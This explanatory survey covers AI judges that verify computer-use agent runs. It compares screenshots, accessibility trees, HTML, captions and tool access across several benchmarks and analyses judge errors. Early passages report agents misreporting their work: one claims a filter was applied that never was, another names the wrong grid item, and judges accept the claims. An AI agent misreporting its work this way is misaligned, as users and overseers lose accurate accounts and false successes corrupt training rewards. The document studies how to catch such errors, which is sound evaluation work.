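In one task, the user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column of a grid. The agent opened the second item in the first row instead, but wrote that the item in the requested position was the energy drink. The judge accepted this and declared that the agent had reached the correct page. Lù and colleagues give this as an example of what can happen when a judge has no screenshots.

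The last screenshot would have been little help, because it would have shown the energy drink's own page, which has no grid. The judge needed the page from before the click. A tree of that page might not have been enough, since it lists the products in order but doesn't usually record how many fit in a row. The judge's published instructions say it will receive the first and last screenshots, but the message template has a place only for the last. If the task began on the page with the grid, the first screenshot could have exposed the mistake.

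Another task, from WorkArena++, required the agent to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although it had never applied a filter. The judge accepted the run and wrote that the agent had applied the filter. Lù and colleagues don't say whether this judge had the tree or the screenshot. Either would probably have shown the unfiltered list if the agent was still on that page at the end, but in a task with several parts it may well have moved on. The list of steps included the failed attempts, so the judge had some reason for doubt even without seeing the page.

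In another case, the agent put a box of cereal in the cart but never bought it. It told the user that it had found the cheapest box with a character on it, Cocoa Puffs. The part of its message that Lù and colleagues quote doesn't mention a purchase, so the judge seems to have added the purchase itself. This makes the case the closest of the three to invented screen content.

AgentRewardBench again doesn't say which view of the page the judge had. A screenshot could have contradicted the supposed purchase only by not showing an order confirmation, and a missing confirmation is harder to notice than an error message. The agent's steps were again the better evidence, because the run ended without a checkout.

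In a fourth case, the judge definitely had the screenshot. The user asked for the driving time between an animal shelter in Pittsburgh and a park. The agent found it but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was on the screen, but it misjudged the agent's last action and accepted the run even though the user never received the answer.

### What page text leaves out and adds

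Lù and colleagues point out that screenshots lack the page structure and hidden attributes that an accessibility tree contains. The tree, in turn, lacks some of the information visible in a screenshot, and HTML differs from both.

| Part of the page | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | HTML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product photograph | Visible | A text description, if the developer wrote one | The same description and the image's address |
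| Chart drawn on a canvas | Visible | Usually an element without contents | An empty canvas tag |
| Red border around a field | Visible | Missing, unless the developer also marked the field as invalid | Often just a class name |
| Words the agent typed into a field | Visible | Usually present | Sometimes the field's original contents instead |
| Text further down the page | Missing until someone scrolls | Usually present | Present |
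| Message that the page's code hides | Missing | Usually missing | Present |

Many maps, charts and online document editors are drawn on a canvas, an area where the page's code paints pixels directly. The browser has a record of the canvas but not of what the pixels depict, so a judge that reads only the accessibility tree could approve a document without receiving any of its text.

Colour is less of a problem on a well-built site, where the red error line is also labelled "alert". It becomes a serious problem when colour is the only signal, as on a booking calendar that shows free days in green and full days in grey. Photographs are worse, because a description such as "TV front view" doesn't give enough detail to compare bezels.

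Browsers keep what a user types separately from the markup, so a completed form can still look empty in the saved HTML. A judge might therefore reject an agent that filled in everything correctly.

The additional text can help or mislead a judge. In the coffee run, the tree might include an error message that is too far down the checkout page to appear in the last screenshot. But a list of previous orders at the bottom of the same page could make a judge think that today's order went through.

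The length of the accessibility trees is also a problem. In the agents' settings, Lù and colleagues kept both visible and invisible elements in the trees and capped the whole input at 40,000 tokens. When a page exceeds such a limit, some of its content has to be removed. If the software cuts off the end, a confirmation at the bottom is lost, much as small type is lost when software shrinks a screenshot.

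### A reward from HTML alone

Page text has worked as the basis for a training reward. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to judge runs on WebArena's sites. The judge reads the instruction, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the last page. Earlier pages are left out because HTML is long and a model can take in a limited amount of text. The judge must answer "YES" or "NO", and the agent receives a reward of 1 if "YES" has the higher probability and 0 otherwise.

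Training with this reward raised the success rate of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B from 4.8% to 42.4% on 165 test tasks. The judge must have been right often enough for the agent to learn from it. But the training method had other new parts, so the gain doesn't measure the judge alone.

The agent in this system also works from HTML and its past actions, so it lacks the same visual information as the judge. If the agent picks the wrong product because the difference shows only in the photographs, the judge can't see it either and may reward the choice.

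A false success here also affects later rounds of training. Qi and colleagues store the runs judged successful and reuse parts of them in those rounds. They also generate new practice tasks from the ones the agent failed. When the judge accepts a failed run, parts of that run can be reused in training, and its task isn't used to generate new ones.

*Weblica* (2026) uses images for the same job. Its judge, GPT-4o, receives the task, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots, and it agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time. It also selected 51,700 successful runs as demonstrations for an earlier stage of training.

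The 88% is an agreement rate, so it can't be compared with the precision that Lù and colleagues report. On their test runs, GPT-4o gave the correct verdict about 86% of the time with the tree and 85% with the screenshot, but its precision was below 70%. Agreement can be high simply because most runs are obvious failures, so the 88% can't be used to work out how many of the 51,700 demonstrations were false successes.

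### A judge that can open the document

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trees and screenshots in *AJ-Bench*, using newer models and a different kind of judge. They replayed each recorded run to its final state on a fresh virtual machine, then let the judge inspect the result with tools. The desktop part of the benchmark covers 104 runs in PowerPoint, Word and Excel.

Two models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, judged these runs with the accessibility tree, with screenshots, and with both. The best input depended on the program:

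- PowerPoint: the tree alone did about as well as both together.
- Word: screenshots alone did best.
- Excel: both together did best.

These results fit the idea that a judge needs whichever record contains the relevant detail. A spreadsheet task can depend on exact cell values as well as formatting, while many changes to a Word document are easiest to check visually. But this is only a plausible explanation, because Shi and colleagues didn't break the errors down by what the judge needed to see.

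Shi and colleagues suggest, as Lù and colleagues did, that combined input can add noise and distract the judge. They don't claim that this is a general rule, and it can't be, because for Excel the combination beat each single input.

There are only 24 Word runs, half of them successes, so one changed verdict moves recall by eight points. Over three repetitions of the Word test with GPT-5-mini and tools, the 95% confidence interval for F1 ran from 60 to 84. That interval reflects only the judge's variation on the same 24 runs, and a different set of runs could shift the result further. I would not choose an input for a Word judge based on this evidence.

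Letting the judge inspect the live program made a much larger difference:

| GPT-5-mini as judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools | False-positive rate without tools | False-positive rate with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 36.8% | 8.8% |

In Excel, the judge accepted far fewer failures once it could look things up. In PowerPoint, the gain came entirely from recognising more successes. This approach, like a coded check, won't work on most recordings of live websites.

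Judges with tools still misread evidence. Shi and colleagues sorted the errors of another judge with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that it had misinterpreted tool output in 60% of its Excel errors and about two-thirds of its Word and PowerPoint errors. These percentages are based on only a handful of errors, but they suggest that a judge can misinterpret the right evidence even when it receives it as text.

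### Disputed successes

All the figures from Lù and colleagues depend on their experts' labels, and researchers at Microsoft have since questioned some of those labels. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert re-examined 30 runs that the benchmark counts as successes and in which the agent had stopped by itself, and judged 8 of them to be failures.

In one of these, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It chose a spring mattress whose picture was a phone screenshot. The original labellers could see the page and still accepted this choice. An accessibility tree probably wouldn't have helped.

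The 27% is the share of sampled success labels that the expert considered wrong (8 of 30), although *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* calls it a false-positive rate. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert applied Microsoft's own guidelines for success, and some of the disagreement may be about how strict to be. Nobody checked runs labelled as failures in the same way, so some of those labels may also be wrong.

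If the 27% held for all 295 successes in the test set, about 79 labels would change. The GPT-4o judge's precision could then fall from 70% to about 51%, assuming it accepted the disputed runs as often as the others. The comparison between inputs would be affected more, because GPT-4o mini gave only 27 more correct verdicts with the best view of the last page than with no view. Changing 79 labels could therefore change the order of the four versions.

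## Agent S3: judging from written descriptions of the screen

A judge can also base its verdict on another model's written description of the screen. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early judge of this kind in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. It is the caption-reading judge that nearly tied with its screenshot version in AgentRewardBench. Agent S3, a newer system, describes what each action changed, which helps its judge choose between runs. But the judge often has no way to tell when a description is wrong.

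### Captions in 2024

The captioner, which described the screen, was Qwen-VL-chat, a small open model. Pan and colleagues trained it on 1,263 screenshots paired with descriptions that GPT-4V wrote and people corrected. They also gave it the output of a text-recognition program to reduce invented details.

Agent S3 does not give its captioner the user's instruction. When the captioner was given the instruction, it was more likely to describe things that would have been relevant to the task but weren't on the screen. The paper gives no figures for this, but it fits the suspicion that a judge may fill in blurred text from the instruction.

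A text-only model, GPT-4 or Mixtral, then read the caption, the list of actions and the instruction, and gave a verdict. For comparison, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-chat judged the screenshots directly. In most tests the judges had only the last screen.

| Judge | Correct on WebArena | Correct on Android |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions read by GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captions read by Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
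| GPT-4V, from the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, from the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |

Splitting the work clearly helped the small model, but GPT-4V did about as well without captions. The WebArena column is less impressive than it looks, because the agent completed only about 14% of the tasks, and a judge that rejected every run would have been right about 85% of the time.

Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge. They attributed about 10% of the caption-based judges' errors (roughly three per judge) to lost or wrong captions, and about 5% of GPT-4V's (one or two) to misread screenshots. Bad reasoning caused half of the errors with GPT-4 or GPT-4V and 70% with Mixtral. Most of the rest came from unclear tasks.

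One caption of a map left out the driving time and gave the public transport time as the driving time. Neither Mixtral nor GPT-4 could have noticed this from the caption, but GPT-4V, which saw the map, judged the run correctly. In another case, an agent failed to fork a code project (make its own copy of it), and every judge, whether or not it used captions, missed the error message on the page.

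The caption-based judge was still useful for training. On iPhone tasks, it compared descriptions of the screen before and after each action, and Pan and colleagues kept only the steps it rated helpful. Training on those steps raised the agent's score from 8 to 14 of 52 test tasks, while training on every step raised it to 11. People agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 sampled steps.

This early method had trouble with clicks, because a model that has only a description of the screen can't easily tell what an action such as "click at (640, 410)" refers to. Pan and colleagues left the problem for later work.

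### How Agent S3 describes a run

Simular Research, a company that builds computer-use agents, introduced Agent S3 in October 2025. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version with newer models. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a component called Behavior Judge picks the best attempt.

First, a vision-language model, here called the narrator, describes every step. For the click on "Place order" in the coffee run, it would receive:

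1. The screenshot before the click, with a red circle drawn where the click will land. (For a drag, coloured circles mark the start and end, with a line between them.)
2. The action, written as a line of code.
3. The screenshot after the click, taken three seconds later to give slow pages time to load.
4. An enlarged square cut from the second screenshot around the pointer. A box on the full screenshot shows where the square came from.

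The narrator compares the two screenshots and lists the relevant changes. Its instructions tell it to ignore things like the clock, to trust the drawn marker over the coordinates in the code, and never to assume that an action worked without clear evidence. A good description of this step would be: "The page reloaded. A red message above the form asks for a phone number. The order form is still open."

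The enlarged square is meant for cases such as a click on "Save" that didn't register. It is less useful when the result appears elsewhere on the screen. The coffee shop's error message is above the form and the button may well be at the bottom, so the narrator would have to find the message in the full screenshot. Keyboard actions get no enlarged square.

For each run, Behavior Judge then receives the first screenshot, the list of changes and the last screenshot. It compares all the runs in one prompt and answers with the number of the best one. (The published prompt doesn't match this description of the method, because it tells the judge to expect every screenshot.) Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried comparing the runs in pairs, but comparing them all at once gave better results with two to five runs and needed fewer model calls.

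Behavior Judge seems to benefit from comparing runs as well as describing them. With ten runs per task by GPT-5 Mini, it raised the success rate from 49.8% to 60.2%. An adapted version of WebJudge, an existing judge, scored each run separately from 1 to 5, and choosing the highest-scoring run for each task gave a success rate of only 50.4%.

### What the 159 problems measured

The main check of the judge's accuracy used OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop programs, with ten GPT-5 runs for each of 361 tasks. On 159 of them, at least one run succeeded and at least one failed, so the judge's choice affected the result. The judge picked a run that passed the benchmark's script 78.4% of the time. Based on the published success rates, a random pick would have passed about 62% of the time.

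Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then inspected the 35 problems where the chosen run had failed the script. They concluded that the judge had been right in all but 12, because the scripts accept only one predefined solution. Counting those choices as correct raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. But they don't report inspecting the runs that passed. If a script passed a bad run, the judge still got credit for choosing it, so 92.8% may be too high.

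Neither percentage is comparable with the precision of a judge that accepts or rejects single runs, because Behavior Judge has to choose a run even when all ten failed. By the scripts' count, that happened on about 74 tasks. Across all 361 tasks, 69.9% of its chosen runs passed the script, and 76.3% counted as successes after the human inspection. If someone used every chosen run as a training demonstration, about 24% to 30% of the demonstrations would be failures.

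The judge's instructions may also suit this benchmark unusually well, because they include rules about preserving spreadsheet layouts and closing Chrome's settings tab. But the method also helped on other systems, where choosing from three runs raised GPT-5's success rate from 50.2% to 56.6% on Windows tasks and from 68.1% to 71.6% on Android tasks.

### Whether describing first helps

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the judge four different records of the same GPT-5 Mini runs:

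| Record of each run | Success rate of the chosen runs |
| --- | --- |
| Short summary of the run | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| Separate caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Changes at each step | 60.2% |

Describing changes beat captioning each screen by about 12 tasks out of 361. The comparison with screenshots is less fair because the judge received only five from each run, so that ten runs would fit into one prompt. Those five may have missed the decisive moment. Plain captions covered every screenshot but beat the five screenshots by only about three tasks.

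A newer paper, *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger advantage for text. It had a model extract the text and visual details from each screenshot before judging 126 web runs. The judge had to decide whether the agent completed the task and whether what it saw supported its answer. With the extracted text, the judge agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when the same model was given screenshots instead.

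The judges that looked at screenshots were again at a disadvantage. They received either the whole run in shrunken images, which lost small details, or a few screenshots at a time, which lost the overall context. Some of the advantage of judging from written descriptions may come from reading every screenshot separately rather than from putting its contents into words.

The quality of the judge model also seems to matter more than that of the narrator. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues swapped the two roles between GPT-5 and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on runs with an average success rate of 33.3%. With Qwen in both roles, the runs the judge chose succeeded 40.9% of the time. Replacing only the narrator with GPT-5 raised this to 44.7%, and replacing only the judge raised it to 49.4%. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that most errors came from reasoning, although the judge in Agent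 S3 also reads two screenshots from each run.

### Twelve failures

With GPT-5 as the judge, invented or wrong descriptions replaced reasoning errors as the main problem. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute 8 of the 12 remaining failures to such descriptions. The other 4 arose when the agent switched between writing code and using the screen.

In one of the eight, a user wanted the colours in a photo to be more vibrant. The agent set the vibrancy to −17.0, which makes the colours duller. The narrator overlooked the minus sign and wrote that the action had changed the vibrancy to 17.0.

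Enlarging part of the screenshot did little to reduce this kind of error, possibly because an enlarged crop adds no detail to the original. Enlarging helps when the software would otherwise shrink the text until it is unreadable, but a minus sign is still a short, thin line beside much more prominent digits. The narrator may also have received the sign and failed to report it, which seems to have been the main problem with Xu and Wang's screen reader. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

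Once the minus sign is missing from the description, even perfect reasoning won't bring it back. Suppose Agent S3 attempts the coffee order twice:

| | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product page | 1 kg | 250 g |
| Narrator's description | "Added a 250 g bag to the basket" | "Added a 250 g bag to the basket" |
| Last screenshot | Order confirmation without the weight | Order confirmation without the weight |

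The judge has the same evidence for both runs, so it has no reason to prefer B. It might even choose A because the agent took fewer steps. Its explanation would quote the description accurately, so someone comparing the two would find nothing wrong. Only the product page's screenshot shows the mistake. A vote among three judges wouldn't help if all three read the same description.

In the photo case, the first and last screenshots could in principle have revealed the error, because the photo should look duller in the last one. But to catch it, a judge given the statement "vibrancy changed to 17.0" would have to favour a slight difference in colour over clear written text.

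### Why longer descriptions won

The four remaining failures had a different cause. Agent S3 can click and type in a program, or write code that edits the file directly. When a user asked it to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", it used code in two of its runs. In one, the agent checked the result and correctly stopped. The judge preferred the other run, in which the agent failed to verify the change, assumed that the code hadn't worked and tried to hide the rows by clicking and typing.

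An edit made by code can hide many rows in a single step, and an open program may not show the change until someone reopens it. A narrator that compares screenshots then has little to describe, whereas a manual attempt produces a long list of sensible-sounding clicks and changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour these richer descriptions, even when the manual steps had overwritten correct work. The judge's instructions to cite and contrast the facts may have contributed, since the longer description contains more facts to cite. But requiring citations raised overall success by about a point, so the requirement seems to have helped on balance.

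### What descriptions leave out

Omissions can also make a judge reject a good run. In one case from Nam and colleagues, an agent recommended a piece of furniture with a round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both, but the extracted text didn't mention them, even though the extraction instructions asked for the contents of product photos. All three judge models wrongly found the answer unsupported. The main judge agreed with people on 86% of the tasks that depended on visual cues, compared with 95% of those that depended on matching the user's words to the site's labels.

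A description can also be wrong because it reports what should have happened. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes CRATE, a judge for phone agents. To save computation, CRATE infers the effect of each action from the screen before the action, without looking at the screen after it. For the click on "Place order", CRATE could easily write that the order was submitted. The judge also receives the last screenshot, which would show the error in this case, but CRATE has no such protection against a wrong inference halfway through a run.

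CRATE nevertheless gave the correct verdict on 93.0% of 116 Android runs, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A judge that relied on the final state reached 91.2% with the same model, or about two fewer runs. The inferred effects apparently did little harm on these tasks, though they may not have helped much either.

One possible safeguard is a second judge that receives the screenshots. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) uses two judges, one that reads captions and step summaries and one that also receives screenshots, and combines their verdicts by consensus. The second judge can catch an error in a caption unless it misreads the same element or relies on the summary.

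### Comparing the images directly

*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) compares screenshots directly instead of using a written description. It runs the screenshots from before and after an action through the same vision encoder, then subtracts one result from the other, patch by patch, to find what changed. It combines the changes with the action and the instruction to estimate the probability that the action succeeded. It also estimates progress on the task and chooses a label such as "no-op" (nothing happened) or "wrong target".

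Qian illustrates this with a schematic example, not a recorded run, in which an agent means to click "Order" but clicks "Share" beside it. A popup appears that an order wouldn't produce, and VisCritic gives the action a low probability of success and labels it "wrong target". A narrator could also catch the mistake if it mentioned the popup, but it could instead write that the agent had clicked "Order". VisCritic uses no written description, so it can't be misled by one in this way. However, it offers less to check than a written explanation, because it produces only scores, a label and a map of the areas that changed.

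On Android tasks, 87.1% of the actions that VisCritic accepted had succeeded, and it recognised 83.4% of the successful ones. The better of two text-based checkers on precision reached 75.6% and 64.3%. Qian also compared three versions with the same final component, using tasks from Android and the web:

| What the checker compared | F1, purely visual changes | F1, changes in content | F1, no change |
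| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text about the expected change | 58.3 | 74.1 | 62.7 |
| Raw pixels | 71.6 | 63.8 | 78.4 |
| Encoded screenshots (VisCritic) | 84.3 | 85.6 | 84.2 |

Text did worst on purely visual changes, such as a highlighted button or a switched icon. But that text described the change that should have happened, while Agent S3's narrator writes its description from both screenshots. So the table doesn't show that VisCritic would beat Agent S3's method, and Qian didn't compare the two.

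VisCritic also helped agents while they worked, by triggering a retry or another recovery step when an action seemed to have failed. It raised the average score of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL across four benchmarks from 27.2% to 32.6%, compared with 31.0% for the best text-based checker. On OSWorld, that text-based checker did slightly better, at 17.4% against 17.1%. Qian suggests that text may have an advantage in desktop programs that display a lot of it.

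Small changes in text remain a weakness. Qian gives the example of a counter going from 3 to 4, which changes only a few pixels. A minus sign in front of 17.0 is no larger, so comparing the images directly might well have missed it too.

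## CUARewardBench: reading errors in desktop screenshots

Nearly half of the wrong verdicts that the Youtu-Agent Team examined for *CUARewardBench* came from a mistake about what was on the screen or what the agent had clicked. Most of the others came from bad reasoning or not knowing the software. The team blamed only one on a screen that lacked the necessary information, and that count is probably too low.

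### Seven judges and 272 runs

In October 2025, the Tencent team collected 272 recorded runs of seven agent models on OSWorld tasks, in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. The team excluded runs of 25 steps or more and tasks that none or nearly all of the agents could do.

People labelled 139 runs as successes and 133 as failures. A run failed if its final state didn't match the instruction, or if the agent had changed something else that the user would have to fix. Harmless extra clicks didn't count against a run.

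The judges were seven open models. They received the instruction and the screenshots, but not the agent's actions or reasoning. The agent's optimistic claims therefore couldn't mislead them, but they had to infer its actions from the screenshots.

The table shows results with the stricter of two prompts. This prompt instructed the judge to count a missing confirmation screen or a skipped input as an error. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

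| Judge | Precision | Successes accepted (of 139) | Failures accepted (of 133) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 82.9% | 107 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.0% | 96 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.6% | 103 | 28 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 75.0% | 99 | 33 |
| SE-WSM-7B | 70.0% | 28 | 12 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 68.4% | 106 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.1% | 70 | 41 |

Learning to operate a computer doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of computer-use runs. GUI-Owl-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B trained further as an agent, accepted nine more failed runs as successes than the original did. It also wrote much shorter reasoning. SE-WSM-7B, the only model tested that was trained specifically to judge such runs, missed most of the successes. Its training data came from 43 Chrome tasks.

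The prompt also made a large difference. The more lenient prompt asked the judge to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the last one showed the task complete. With this prompt, GLM accepted 129 successes instead of 107, but also 39 failures instead of 22. Its wrong verdicts fell only slightly, from 54 to 49.

### Fifty-three wrong verdicts

The team sorted 53 of GLM's errors with the strict prompt, nearly all of them. GLM rejected about 32 good runs and accepted about 22 bad ones, based on the published percentages.

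| Type of error | Number | Share | Example | Wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | Argued against its own correct reading of a decimal-separator setting | Rejected |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | Overlooked characters without strike-through | Accepted |
| Action understanding | 9 | 17.0% | Thought the agent hadn't clicked "OK" | Rejected |
| Missing software knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | Took magnifying the whole screen for enlarging the text | Accepted |
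| Information absent from the screen | 1 | 1.9% | Had no way to see the size of a compressed image | Rejected |

In the strike-through case, the agent had to cross out a line of text but missed the last few characters. This is a clear misread, because the untouched characters were on the screen. To notice them, the judge had to check the end of the line for a missing stroke about as small as the minus sign that Agent S3's narrator overlooked. A program that reads the document file could check the formatting of every character.

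Small formatting errors may be a wider problem for this judge. GLM accepted 4 of the 14 failed runs in LibreOffice's word processor, but only 1 of the 17 in its spreadsheet program. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the text-size case, the user wanted larger text, but the agent magnified everything on the screen. Ubuntu has a separate setting for each, but the judge lacked this information and treated them as the same. Adding a sentence about these settings to the prompt might have helped, whereas a sharper screenshot would not have.

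These shares are rough because they come from only 53 errors. The true share of visual errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%, even for the same judge and prompt. CUARewardBench also doesn't explain how it assigned errors to categories, and a judge's explanation often fits more than one. It doesn't report how many errors in each category were false successes and how many were wrongly rejected runs, so we can't tell from the table which type of error would do the most damage to training data.

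### Marking where the agent clicked

A dialog box closes whether an agent clicks "OK", clicks "Cancel" or presses Escape, and the screenshots before and after can look the same whichever action the agent took. In CUARewardBench's example, the agent clicked "OK", but the judge concluded that the agent had never confirmed the change.

*CUARewardBench* counts this as a misunderstood action. But the click was in the recording and not in the judge's input, so the judge may have lacked information rather than misread anything. It could still have worked out what happened if the result of the click was visible elsewhere on the screen, but the paper doesn't say whether it was.

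Drawing a red circle where the agent clicked, as Agent S3 does for its narrator, supplies the missing information. The circle has to go on the screenshot from just before the click, because the button is gone in the next one. The judge can then see a circle on "OK" in one screenshot and the dialog closed in the next, so it doesn't have to guess which button closed it.

*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a similar method for a model that checks a desktop agent's steps. This method also draws boxes around the parts of the screen that changed. Marking a click takes no extra model call because the agent has already supplied the location. Keyboard shortcuts get no mark, so a judge would still need the list of actions to know that an agent had confirmed a dialog by pressing Enter.

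The circle also can't prove that the program responded to the click. For that, the judge still has to compare the two screenshots.

The Youtu-Agent Team writes that marks significantly reduce these errors, but gives no figures. The closest evidence is its separate test of 346 single steps, where one prompt used red circles and the other didn't. GLM judged 67.9% of the steps correctly with the circles and 66.9% without them, but it also accepted about 91 of the 164 bad steps with the circles and 53 without. However, the prompt with circles showed the run only up to the step in question, which can make a bad step look reasonable, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of the circles.

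### When the screen doesn't contain the answer

CUARewardBench attributes only one case to missing information. A user wanted an image compressed to under 600 KB, and the agent did this correctly in GIMP. No screenshot showed the file size, so the judge couldn't have misread it.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether a careful person with the same screenshots could have given the right verdict. If so, the judge misread something or reasoned badly, and a better model or a larger image might help. If not, the judge needs another source of evidence. For the compressed image, a command that prints the file size would be enough.

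Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Interactive Reward Agent* that missing information is much more common than its 1.9% share of errors suggests. They assembled 321 desktop runs, partly from OSWorld tasks, and sorted the tasks by the evidence needed to check them. Only 40 could typically be checked from the visible interface. Another 89 required checking hidden settings, and 192 required opening a file the agent had produced.

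They also gave three models the first and last screenshots of each run:

| Model | Correct verdicts, two screenshots | Correct verdicts, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8% | 85.0% |

The tools let the judge run commands, read files and operate the programs. Without them, GPT-5.5 did no better than a small open model. This is hard to explain if misreading was the main problem, and easier to explain if all three models lacked the same information. However, some of that information may have been in the screenshots from the middle of the run, which none of them received.

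*CUARewardBench* might find so few errors of this kind for at least two reasons. If a run looks plausible, a judge will often guess correctly, and a lucky guess isn't counted as an error. The labels may also miss some cases, because people were labelling old recordings and, like the judge, would have had trouble noticing a failure that never appeared on the screen, unless they consulted OSWorld's checking scripts.

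*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16 failed runs on OSWorld tasks. A person noted the first step at which each failure became visible in the screenshots, but in six runs it never did. A judge working from step-by-step descriptions of the screen found the right step in 7 of the 10 visible failures and came close in two more, but it was wrong about all six failures that never became visible.

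That sample probably contains an unusually large share of invisible failures, because the runs followed programs that often work through scripts and a judge with access to the machine had selected them. But the study still shows why the distinction matters, since the same judge was quite good at detecting one kind of failure and useless at detecting the other.

Unsaved work is a familiar example. Suh and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet closed before saving, or a GIMP edit the agent never exported, can look correct in every screenshot.

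A screen can also make a finished task look unfinished. In one of Shi, Wu and colleagues' runs, an agent correctly filled in a column of customer numbers with a command, but the open spreadsheet didn't refresh. GPT-5.5, given only screenshots, read the outdated screen correctly and so rejected the run.

### Errors by a judge with tools

A judge with access to the machine can still make mistakes. The tool-using judge in *Interactive Reward Agent* first lists the conditions that must hold if the task is complete, then looks for evidence of each one. Two of its errors with GPT-5.5 show how this process can fail.

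In the first case, a user wanted a video to fill the whole screen in VLC, a media player. The agent switched to full-screen mode, but the last screenshot showed the menu and progress controls. The judge took them as proof that the video was still in a window and rejected the run.

This looks like a misread. VLC can show its controls temporarily over a full-screen video, and the judge seems to have mistaken them for the fixed controls of an ordinary window. The benchmark's script determined whether the video was full-screen by comparing the window size with the screen size. The judge could have done the same with its tools but didn't.

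The second case is less clear. A user wanted Chrome to warn them whenever they visited a potentially harmful website. The judge looked through Chrome's preference files, opened the security settings, found "Standard protection" and accepted the run. The script required "Enhanced protection", so the judge's acceptance counts as a false success.

The judge had the information it needed and read the setting correctly, but it accepted one level of protection when the script required another. Shi, Wu and colleagues describe this as a mistake about the criterion. That seems right as far as the script is concerned, but a reasonable person could have accepted the run, because the user never mentioned a level and standard protection also warns about sites that are known to be dangerous.

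In another CUARewardBench example, a user asked for the "Solarized Dark" theme in the terminal, and the judge rejected the run because the colours weren't exactly those of that theme. This counts as an error because the script accepts any dark theme. The scripts look inconsistent, since this one required less than the user had asked for and the one in the earlier example required more. Some of the judge's recorded errors are therefore disagreements about what the user wanted.

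### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

The Youtu-Agent Team also tried to make verdicts more reliable by combining three judges: Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict prompt, and GLM with each of the two prompts. The verdict is success if all three accept a run and failure if all three reject it. Otherwise there is no verdict.

The counts below are again calculated from the published percentages.

| | GLM alone, strict prompt | Majority of three | Unanimous |
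| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes accepted | 107 | 120 | 79 |
| Failures accepted | 22 | 27 | 9 |
| Successes rejected | 32 | 19 | 6 |
| Failures rejected | 111 | 106 | 84 |
| No verdict | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Precision | 82.9% | 81.6% | 89.8% |

Requiring agreement raised precision to 89.8%, but left 94 of the 272 runs, or 35%, without a verdict. Of these, 54 were successes.

The third judge, GLM with the lenient prompt, mostly made joint rejections more reliable. It rarely rejects successful runs, so requiring its agreement reduced the number of wrongly rejected successes from 18 to 6. The two strict judges had jointly accepted only nine failures, and adding the third judge didn't remove any of those.

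The nine remaining false successes suggest that the judges often make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only about one of the 133 failures:

133 × (22/133) × (24/133) × (39/133) ≈ 1.2

Some overlap in the judges' errors is expected, since two of the three judges are the same model and may repeat the same misreads, as Xu and Wang's screen reader did. But the two different models also overlapped more than they would by chance. With the strict prompt, both accepted the same nine failed runs, compared with about four if their errors were independent. Some runs may be harder to judge, and Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to be lenient in the same way.

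Someone collecting training examples would need about 35% more runs, with three verdicts on each, to get as many true successes as GLM alone provides, which may be acceptable. A bigger worry is that if the judges disagree mostly about difficult or unusual runs, those runs will be left out and the agent will learn mainly from the easy ones. The team raises this possibility but hasn't tested the method in training.

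For a weaker agent that succeeds in a fifth of its runs, the same error rates would give a precision of about 68% for the unanimous verdicts and about 54% for GLM alone.

### Screenshot judges in late 2026

*VeriCUA*, from October 2026, reports more recent figures. It tested a judge running on Gemini 3 Flash that received the instruction and the last screenshot and answered in one word. The paper's VeriCUA method instead inspects the machine after the run, reading files and databases as well as the screen.

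| Tasks | Screenshot judge: false-positive rate | Screenshot judge: precision | *VeriCUA*: false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 79.3% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 68.2% | 13.9% |
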